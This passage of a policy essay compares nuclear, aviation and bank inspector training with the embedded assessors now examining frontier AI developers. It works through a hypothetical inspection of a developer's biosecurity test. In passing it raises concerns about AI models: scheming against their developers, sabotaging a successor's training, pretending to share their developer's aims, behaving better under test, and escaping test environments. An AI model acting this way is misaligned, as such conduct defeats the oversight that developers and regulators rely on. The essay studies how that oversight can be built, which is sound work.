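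That answer covered less than it seems to. The complaint was about the Gulfstream, but the auditors had checked every operations inspector in two offices, and the released version of their report doesn't identify the aircraft the 16 inspectors worked on. By then the FAA also counted inspectors as qualified if they had on-the-job training but hadn't taken the course. The agency said MAX evaluators had their own training requirements but didn't list them in its letters, so the committee could not check the claim from the letters alone.

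The course that the 16 inspectors lacked teaches people how to test pilots, so an inspector who had taken it would not necessarily have known more about MCAS or been more likely to put it in the board's report. To support the Senate committee's suspicion of a link between the training lapse and the crashes, investigators would have had to show that MAX evaluators lacked training and that the training would have changed their evaluation. Wicker's letter raised both possibilities and asked for the records needed to test the first.

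### Missing records at the NRC

The FAA and its auditors could at least base their arguments on a list of who had completed what. The Region II case led the NRC Office of the Inspector General to ask whether the NRC could produce such a list for its own staff. In its 2025 audit, the office checked 148 people whose jobs required a qualification.

| Result | Staff |
|---|---|
| Record in one of the NRC's two main systems | 85 |
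| Proof supplied by a division director on request | 15 |
| Still in training | 41 |
| No record | 7 |

Excluding the 41 trainees, the NRC could document the qualifications of 100 of 107 people, though for 15 of the 100 it had to ask a manager. The auditors gave no opinion on whether the other seven were qualified, because all had years of technical experience and may have earned qualifications that were never filed.

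The sample doesn't give an error rate for NRC inspectors, because it wasn't random and wasn't aimed at resident inspectors. The auditors chose it based on risk and comments in a staff survey. It consisted of regional security risk analysts and staff in three headquarters divisions that mostly review reactor designs and licences.

The weaknesses behind the missing records still affect inspections. When a regional office borrows staff from headquarters, it has no central database of their qualifications, so it relies on emails, phone calls or word of mouth. The NRC had also cut many of the training coordinators who tracked new recruits' progress, as part of a plan to shrink the agency. That left the job mainly to first-line supervisors, who change posts often.

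Staff also have to keep their qualifications current. In the auditors' survey, 67 percent of respondents said they tracked their refresher training themselves, and only 11 percent got automatic emails when it was due. Only about a quarter of the staff surveyed responded, so these figures are approximate. Many of the companies that the NRC regulates use commercial software that marks overdue training in yellow or red and emails the employee. They told the auditors they needed it because a lapse in training could affect safety.

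## Who examines frontier AI developers today

In late 2026, a few government bodies and private organisations examine frontier AI developers, and most of them hired their examiners for skills they already had. No government appears to have an AI equivalent of the NRC's qualification journals.

### Three government bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, including machine learning researchers and specialists in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Its advertised salaries reached about £145,000, far more than most civil servants earn but less than leading AI companies pay. The institute tests what models can do, including whether they could help someone break into a computer network. The government set it up without legal powers over developers, so it can test a model before release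 only if the company agrees.

Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, also tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies. The White House's June 2026 executive order on AI security also relied on companies volunteering their models, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, estimates that a draft House bill would give CAISI about $100 million a year, and expects the main constraints to be the cost of experts whom industry also wants and of computers cleared for classified work. Testing a finished model takes much less computing power than training one.

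The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three that can force a developer to cooperate. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after the rules took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and ultimately order a model off the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

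When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists, so far fewer can examine a model. The EU AI Act doesn't provide for permanent inspectors at developers like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at nuclear plants.

### How the UK reached its first evaluation

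The UK government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with £100 million in funding, and named Ian Hogarth as its chair in June. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which changed its name to the AI Security Institute in 2025. In May 2024 the institute published its first test results, on five large language models that it didn't name.

| Starting point | Months until the first published results |
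|---|---|
| Government announces the taskforce, April 2023 | 13 |
| Hogarth becomes chair, June 2023 | 11 |
| Taskforce becomes the institute, November 2023 | Just over 6 |

The first tests took place some time before the institute published the results, so the real intervals are shorter.

The government did this by hiring people who were already experts. Early research leaders included Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The taskforce reported that its researchers had a combined 50 years of experience in frontier AI in September 2023, and 150 years by the end of October.

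Other governments could copy this approach only while there are enough experts to hire. The institute's early work was also narrower than an inspector's. Its researchers could measure a model's abilities without knowing how its developer made decisions, and they didn't have to prove violations that the developer disputed.

### Looking beyond the finished model

Until recently, private evaluators also tested models mostly just before release. Apollo Research, a private organisation that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because companies use new models internally long before release and a misaligned model could use that time to sabotage the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everything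 its models do.

Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The problem arose long before the final version, so testing that version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants access to AI companies. Still, its point about procedures is hard to dispute, since testing a model can't show whether the company would notice the model misbehaving.

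METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined companies as well as models in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR sent each company a private report, and the company decided which non-public information METR could publish. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than whenever a company releases a model.

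Money doesn't seem to be METR's main limit. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months to pay for risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and other work.

### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these assessors should be able to watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

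The first team came from METR. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving the team this access. The team's six members can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic also gave them equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

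METR publishes its own results. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

On November 5, three weeks after the announcement, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the assessment, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose that there were redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

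Anthropic has a reasonable case for withholding the evidence, since details of how to speed up AI research would help its competitors, and faster progress elsewhere may be dangerous. But METR reported that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this kind of dependence six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders could tell competent evaluators from weak or overly friendly ones. The NRC has a signed journal and a board's verdict for each inspector. AI evaluators have no such qualification, so outsiders have to judge them mainly by their published work, and heavy redaction makes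 that harder.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the description of each organisation's planned work.

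| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records, and some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts of its behaviour, and monitoring records |
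| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception | A handful of models, selected internal tests, and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

METR's role at OpenAI is the closest to an inspector's. METR's staff can set their own priorities and decide what to search for within the chosen training run. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor models.

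Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell its staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

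Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a smaller role. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which its staff get six weeks on site from early December. They can read raw chains of thought and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

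Transluce says this is not employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

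For an NRC resident inspector, the nearest equivalent would be working without the plant's daily meetings and problem reports. OpenAI and its assessor also agree in advance on most of what the assessor will examine. An assessor with a narrow scope can still examine its assigned question carefully, but it is less likely to find a problem that the company did not think to include.

OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. Whether OpenAI widens access then will be a good test of its explanation.

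Goodfire's findings, unlike those of the other three, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Because Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, it isn't inspecting the company, though its work may be useful safety research.

### How the developers chose their assessors

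The companies chose the organisations themselves, mostly ones they already knew. METR had spent the previous year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. It had also recently tested OpenAI's monitoring, and Apollo had tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. METR is now working with both companies, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI total 12 people, about the size of one recent class of IAEA inspectors.

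Anthropic says evaluators must know how to assess frontier models and how such tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They must also be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. At OpenAI, Transluce is taking no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. States have a similar power over IAEA inspectors through designation, but a state can't choose which agency inspects it.

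Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

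The point about authority seems strongest, because more staff or stricter conflict rules wouldn't fix it. The social ties are harder to avoid, because most people who know how frontier models are built learned it at the companies or alongside people who work there. The NRC faces a milder version of this problem and limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

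Anthropic is also trying to enlarge the pool of assessors. It is working with SecureBio and with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Spread evenly, that is at least $400 million a year between them, about four times the $100 million a year that the draft House bill implies for CAISI. A government body hiring from the same small pool would have to compete with that spending.

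### The comparison with bank examiners

In his September commitment, which Gyges quotes, Amodei cited bank regulators as a precedent because they sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. A recruit at a US bank regulator, often a recent graduate, takes courses, works on examinations under experienced colleagues and has to pass tests to become a commissioned examiner, who can lead an examination. This takes roughly three to five years, longer than the NRC's 24-month limit for residents.

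| | Commissioned US bank examiner | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About three to five years of official training | Earlier research and evaluation work |
| Right to enter | The law gives it | Anthropic gives it |
| Power to require changes | Yes, through the regulator | No |
| Reports | Normally confidential | Public, with redactions |

Someone who joined a bank regulator in April 2023, when the UK announced its taskforce, might still not be commissioned by December 2026. AI evaluators can start sooner because they arrive with technical skills, while many bank recruits learn the subject on the job. But bank examiners also spend those years learning when to press a manager for an answer and how to support a criticism that the bank disputes. Assessors at AI companies have had much less time to practise this, and they have no legal powers to use if a company refuses.

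METR is more open than bank regulators, which normally keep their examination reports secret. Because the public can't check a bank examiner's reasoning, it relies instead on the regulator's legal authority and training system. Anthropic's arrangement has neither, so it needs published evidence more than a bank regulator does.

### Proposals that would need inspectors

Wills proposes something close to bank supervision. A statute would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level. They would start by collecting regular reports and sharing good safety practices among companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's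 licence.

In this order, new supervisors could learn the job before they had to make decisions that a company would fight. Wills accepts that companies could win over supervisors, especially when they can offer much higher salaries. Access to company secrets would also make supervisors a target for hackers. Private evaluators already face that risk. METR has disclosed that attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

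OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proposals for US law eight days apart in June 2026. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had the expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would also have to hire independent auditors every year, and organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess matters such as security and internal monitoring.

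Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would go further. Khan describes it as FAA-style testing, in which the government could block or reverse a release if the model failed.

| Proposal | Who would examine developers | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Wills | Public supervisors | Yes |
| OpenAI | CAISI, plus private auditors and assessors | No |
| Anthropic | A government testing regime | Yes |

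Testers' qualifications matter more when the testers can stop a release. If a company can lose months of revenue because of a test, it will challenge the tester's methods and competence. The FAA's dispute over its pilot testers shows how hard such a challenge is to settle when the training rules are unclear. An FAA-style regime for AI would also have to recruit largely from the few companies it would regulate.

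OpenAI's plan seems easier to staff, but Khan points out that its deadline rule makes the evaluation weakest when CAISI is most overloaded, because models are released even if the agency is short of people. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. That would protect the evaluation, but slow government hiring would delay companies' releases, and the companies would probably lobby for shorter tests as well as for more staff.

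### Whether enough assessors exist

Khan mainly objects to the order in which OpenAI's plan would take effect. The plan assumes a pool of outsiders qualified to audit frontier AI, but Khan argues that no meaningful pool exists. CAISI would have to write the standards, certify assessors and help fund new organisations, which would take years. Meanwhile, Congress could quickly override state laws such as California's SB 53, which is already in force. That could leave the country without working rules at either the state or federal level.

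Khan wrote in June, before the METR and OpenAI arrangements began. Those programmes show that some capable assessors exist, and METR produced a substantial report within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that embedded assessment has no agreed standards, and Anthropic adds that nobody has settled how to pay for it. Transluce will document its working conditions using a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. That is a start, but a certification system would also need a way to decide whether a person is competent.

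If Cotra is right, such a test would be difficult to write. Researchers haven't settled on a way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies' safety claims are often too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore wants outside teams to investigate more like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for evidence, before anyone tries to audit compliance. An NRC trainee can learn to check a valve against a drawing because engineers agree on where the valve should be, but there is no agreed standard yet for some of the most serious AI risks.

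This weakens the case for an early licensing exam more than it weakens the case for hiring inspectors. Government staff could already check some concrete things, such as whether a company's monitoring covers all its internal use of AI, or whether the company followed its own published policy. They could also learn by working on the investigations that Cotra proposes.

Khan thinks Congress should consider having the government do the assessments itself. Certifying private assessors makes sense when there are too many companies for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors would not depend on fees from the companies they examine, and they could work more easily with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Six assessors at each of five developers would be 30 people, not counting managers, replacements or time for training.

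Thirty is far fewer than the FAA's thousands of inspectors, but Khan expects the government would have to hire people who had worked at frontier AI companies. OpenAI's blueprint suggests special hiring powers like those the government used for its CHIPS semiconductor programme. Khan notes that these speed up recruitment but don't close the pay gap. The government would also need rules on which former employers a new inspector could examine, and with only five companies, each restriction would rule out a large share of that inspector's work.

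## Which parts of inspector training carry over to frontier AI

Much of what a resident inspector learns has little to do with reactors. The NRC groups the skills it wants into four areas: the legal basis of regulation, technical expertise, regulatory practice, and personal and interpersonal effectiveness. Someone inspecting an AI developer would need all four, but the technical expertise would have to change by far the most.

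The table compares the main components of the NRC's competency-based task list and two components of IAEA safeguards with the most similar work at a frontier AI developer.

| Component | What the inspector practises now | Nearest task at an AI developer | Does the training carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivity and conduct | Responding to misconduct by colleagues or plant staff | The same, plus handling job offers and old friends at the company | As it is |
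| Receiving allegations | Recording a worker's concern and protecting the worker's identity | Taking a report that a team skipped a safety test | Almost as it is |
| Dealing with the company and the public | Interviews, exit meetings, public meetings | The same | Almost as it is |
| Site access and security | Radiation training, badges, protective equipment | Handling model files and confidential research safely | With changes |
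| Emergency response | Reporting from the control room and checking the plant's classification | Responding to a stolen model, or one acting outside its permissions | With changes |
| Choosing what to inspect by risk | Using calculated risk figures | Deciding which model, test or safeguard to check | With changes |
| Judging and writing up findings | Proving a deficiency and grading it | Showing that a developer broke its own policy or the law | With changes |
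| Technical knowledge | Courses on one type of reactor | How developers train, test and monitor models | Hardly at all |
| Checking declarations | Comparing reports, records and measurements | Checking declared training runs and models | With changes |
| Detecting undeclared activity | Noticing buildings, equipment or traces that don't fit | Finding unreported training runs or internal use | Hardly at all |

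### Conduct, allegations and dealing with people

The NRC gives candidates ethical dilemmas in the final assessment and asks what they would do and whom they would tell. An AI inspectorate could run the same exercise with new scenarios, such as a developer offering an inspector a job halfway through an inspection, or a former colleague mentioning an unreleased result over dinner. Such situations would probably come up more often than at the NRC, because there are few frontier developers and many inspectors would have worked for one of them.

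Training in how to receive allegations carries over to frontier AI with little change. NRC trainees learn when to bring in a more experienced inspector, how to explain what will happen next, and how to spot signs that staff are afraid to raise safety concerns. An engineer at an AI company who reports that her team skipped a test needs the same treatment as a welder who reports a faked record.

Inspectors would find it harder to hide a source's identity at an AI company. If only eight people know about a test, an inspector who asks about it the next morning has probably revealed the source. One solution is to ask for the records of several tests during a routine inspection, including the suspect one. Trainers would need to add exercises on this.

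Interviewing staff, getting documents out of a company and presenting results to managers who disagree are general skills. The NRC also teaches resident inspectors what they may post on personal social media accounts. This training would matter more in AI, since a careless remark about an unreleased model could move share prices or help a competitor.

### Access and emergencies

Much of the NRC's access training protects inspectors from hazards at the plant. At an AI developer, the main danger would be to the developer, because an inspector's hacked laptop could let someone steal a model. Access training would therefore be mainly about information security, such as working only on the developer's equipment and copying as little as possible. NRC trainees also have to show that they can find a plant's status reports, work schedules and problem reports in its computer system. This part carries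 over, because an AI inspector would spend much of the week doing the equivalent.

AI inspectors could practice a resident nuclear inspector's emergency steps in exercises where a model is stolen or escapes the company's test environment. But a resident inspector can check how the plant classified an emergency against agreed conditions for each level, and AI developers share no such scale. Until they do, trainees can learn whom to call and what to report, but not how to tell whether the company has underrated the event.

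### Choosing what to inspect and proving a finding

Resident inspectors at nuclear plants choose inspections partly by the calculated risk of core damage. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for a frontier model, but its inspectors should still look first where something has just changed, where the safety margin is thin, or where an earlier problem might recur.

The steps from observation to finding would carry over to frontier AI, because a company can fail to meet its own standard whether it runs a reactor or trains a model. The NRC teaches trainees the minimum information they need to defend a deficiency, and instructors of AI inspectors could teach this the same way. Grading is harder to transfer, because the NRC can grade many reactor findings by how much they raise the risk of core damage, while an AI agency would have to invent a scale and examples that show trainees where each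 grade begins.

### Technical knowledge and safeguards skills

An AI inspector would not need the NRC's compulsory series of reactor courses. The replacement would cover how developers train models, which versions they save, how they test for dangerous abilities and how they monitor models in use. An experienced reactor inspector would start this course knowing less about the subject than a recent computer science graduate.

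Some safeguards work has a closer parallel. An AI inspector could audit a developer's declarations much as the IAEA audits a state's, by comparing the declared training runs with data centre logs and bills from cloud companies. Accounting for computing power in this way could reveal an undeclared training run, but it couldn't show that every copy of a model was where it should be. Stealing plutonium leaves less in the store, whereas a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

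Training a model leaves no dust for an inspector to collect, and a developer can do it in an ordinary-looking data centre. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether governments could license frontier models as the US Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. They suggest that companies supplying computing power might notice a very large training run because it needs so much equipment and money. That could help a regulator find a new developer, but it would do little to reveal a modest change to an existing model, or training in a country that doesn't cooperate.

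Ordinary access would probably reveal more inside a company that already admits inspectors. Wills expects supervisors who can read documents and talk to staff to learn about abilities that a developer hasn't announced and models it uses only internally.

### One inspection at an AI developer

Suppose a developer has a policy for testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Before each release, it must test the version it plans to release, with safeguards switched off so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The model attempts each of 60 tasks ten times, for a total of 600 runs. If it succeeds in more than 50 percent of them, the developer can't release it without stronger safeguards. A manager outside the product team must sign the result. The developer has announced a score of 38 percent.

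An inspector might choose to check this claim because the release log shows that the developer kept training the model until shortly before launch. A late change is a good reason to check, as it is when a plant has just reassembled a pump.

The inspector first needs to work out which tests counted toward the company's decisions on risk levels, because a document may report others too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, separates these tests from "additional informational assessments". The inspector then writes down what the records should show: the policy in force on the day of the test, 600 runs on a single version of the model, and a signature dated before the release. NRC trainees likewise learn to set out the requirements and expected conditions before an inspection. Doing this first makes the company's explanations less likely to influence what the inspector expects.

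The next item is the model's version, which a developer can identify by the file's hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The hash in the test log doesn't match the released model's because the company tested a version saved on October 20 and then trained it for another two weeks.

Real models also change shortly before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation got access to the model on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. It delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant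 that refused all of them. Variants with full production safeguards refused throughout.

The variants SecureBio tested used the same underlying model with different safeguards. An inspector therefore has to record the safeguard settings as well as the hash, or two different test conditions will look identical in the records.

The invented inspector then counts the runs. The log lists 540 completed runs and 60 crashes, which the company counted as failures. It reported 228 successes out of 600, or 38 percent. Leaving out the crashes gives 228 out of 540, or 42 percent. Even if all 60 crashed runs had succeeded, the score would have been 288 out of 600, or 48 percent. So the crashes can't have hidden a score above the limit for the version the company tested.

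The earlier results don't settle anything about the version the company released, so the inspector asks the company to repeat the test on that version and watches. All 600 runs finish, and the model succeeds in 282, or 47 percent. This is below the limit, but random variation alone could move the result about four percentage points either way, and by more if attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the model's true success rate might be just over 50 percent. The company's policy has no rule for this case.

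The inspector then asks the evaluation engineer to explain the crashes, and asks the release manager who decided that the extra training didn't call for a new test and whether anyone objected. If someone objected and the company went ahead anyway, the mismatch is more serious.

Under the NRC's logic this is clearly a deficiency, because the company broke its own rule and should have noticed the problem from its release log. It is less clear whether the deficiency is more than minor. The rerun stayed under the limit, so the mistake did not lead to the release of a model that exceeded it. But the company reported a score of 38 percent to the public when the released model scored 47, and a new agency would have to decide whether that counts as an actual effect. The inspector presents the finding at an exit meeting and later checks that the company's internal record describes the problem accurately,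 as resident inspectors do with a nuclear plant's corrective action reports.

Someone with good general training could check the versions, runs, dates and signature after a fairly short course. A machine learning specialist would have to judge whether the testers had tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, and whether two weeks of extra training was likely to matter. Neither the generalist nor the specialist could look up whether 50 percent was the right limit.

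Developers change published results, sometimes for good reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was 4.2 percent in the early copies and 2 percent in one saved about two hours after OpenAI announced the final version. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2 to 9.4 percent, and four other metrics changed. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance users would get.

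The rates fell for both models, so OpenAI more likely changed how it ran or scored the test than changed Astra. An inspector could check by asking for the runs behind both sets of numbers, while readers of the announcement have only the company's explanation.

Inspectors would also have to track document versions. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, partly to clarify which tests it had built after training the model. That matters to inspectors, since a model may do well on a test simply because its training included something similar.

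### What the older fields have and AI lacks

An NRC trainee doing an equivalent inspection would start from a written procedure that lists the references to collect, whereas the AI inspector in the example had to make that list. This is probably the easiest gap between the two fields to close, since a few experienced people could draft useful procedures in months and improve them after each inspection. Settled standards will take longer, because the people writing them must first agree on what counts as a dangerous result.

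Reactor designs change slowly. Most US power reactors are decades old, so a course on one type stays useful for a resident inspector's whole tour at a plant, and often for the next tour.

Simulator training carries over to frontier AI better than it seems to. Trainees at the NRC can take the emergency part of their final assessment in a reactor simulator, because they can't practise on a real accident. An AI developer can give trainees an isolated copy of the actual model, whereas a nuclear plant can't copy its reactor. The company's response is harder to simulate, including who notices a problem first, who has the authority to shut a model down, and what people leave out when they phone the regulator.

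Incident data can't be produced on demand. Resident inspectors search a database of operating experience at other plants to work out whether the same events could happen at theirs. They also review the event reports that plants must send to the NRC. Carpenter and Ezell think AI will need considerable time and money to build anything comparable, since reporting systems for side effects of medicines took decades to develop.

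The shortage of mentors is the most immediate problem. The NRC gives its mentors written notes on each task, with scenarios and advice on what to look for, so that trainees in different regions face the same standard. A first class of AI inspectors would have neither the notes nor anyone who had done the job. An experienced NRC or FAA inspector could still teach them how to interview, handle allegations and write up findings without knowing much about AI. The natural teachers for the technical half work at developers or at the organisations now assessing them, and an agency would have to be careful about letting either decide who qualifies.

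### How fast technical training would date

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the one for GPT-6.2 on November 17, 75 days later. If flagship models kept arriving at that rate, a trainee who took the NRC's full 24 months to qualify would see nine more released in that time. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

Tests of AI models become outdated along with the models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve without instructions. At its launch, the best frontier system tested, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, according to R&D World. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that OpenAI had built to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also matched or beat people on the number of moves needed, although the designers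 had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even after they could solve the games.

Models can now also solve a test much closer to an inspector's work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. It was the institute's hardest test of this kind. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, both models solved it with their cyber safeguards switched off. The test can therefore no longer show the limits of the strongest models' abilities, and an inspector trained to rely on it would already need to learn a harder one.

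Some technical knowledge should stay useful for years, such as how to match a tested version to a released one, how much a score can vary by chance, and how test questions leak into training data. Knowledge of which tests are still hard, which attacks work and what the newest models can do may last only months. I'd put the first kind in the qualification programme and teach the second in frequent briefings for all inspectors, qualified or not. Otherwise an agency would have to rewrite its exam several times a year, and its newest inspectors would have more up-to-date knowledge than their supervisors.

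### Whether there is enough to teach

The strongest doubts about training AI inspectors come from the comparison with medicines. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test a product before going further, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. They argue that this works for medicines because the regulator can say exactly what the product is, knows most of what could go wrong, and can see that the company is running its trials. For example, doctors know how to measure liver damage, and trials on large numbers of patients show how often a drug causes it.

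Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. A developer or a customer can change a model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, so it is unclear when a modified model becomes a new product, or whether earlier test results still apply. Regulators can't list everything that might go wrong, let alone estimate how likely each failure is. Testers tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators ran stress tests that didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than afterwards.

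If that is right, a qualification board has little to examine people on. Researchers still disagree about what to measure. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that safety evaluations rely on fixed benchmarks, outside raters and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. They want evaluators to measure how much more harm a person could do with a model than with conventional tools. On their view, an inspector trained to interpret benchmark scores would have learned to use the wrong measure.

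Supporters of early training point out that most of an inspector's skills are general. Wills argues that supervision suits industries where the government knows less than the companies and the rules are still unsettled, because supervisors can build expertise as they go. He counts aviation and nuclear power among the industries where supervision is well established. On this view, an agency can pair machine learning specialists with trained inspectors, as the NRC does with metallurgists, so not every inspector needs to be a machine learning expert.

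The best reply to the critique is that it is aimed at a veto over products. In the hypothetical inspection, nobody needed a general definition of a frontier model, because the hash identified the file and the company's policy supplied the standard. Carpenter and Ezell's own history of drug regulation also supports this reply. In 1906 Congress gave the federal government power to inspect drugs already on sale and remove them from the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became mandatory only in 1962. Inspectors therefore worked for decades before there was an agreed test to enforce.

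Critics reasonably reply that drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that learning by experience is a poor plan if the worst harms arrive early and can't be undone. Inspecting companies against their own policies also rewards the ones that promise least, since a developer with a vague policy will rarely break it. Mature regulatory systems struggle to enforce even clear commitments. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they owed, or 31 percent. Disclosure works much better in banking, but it is backed by a large workforce, which Carpenter and Ezell put at more than 60,000 US government bank examiners.

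The critique seems to me decisive against certifying that someone can judge whether a model is safe to release. It is much weaker against certifying people for narrower tasks, as the FAA does. An agency could already define and assess tasks such as confirming that a developer tested the version it released, or taking an allegation from an engineer. Vague company policies would remain a problem, but one for legislators, who can require developers to make commitments specific enough to check.

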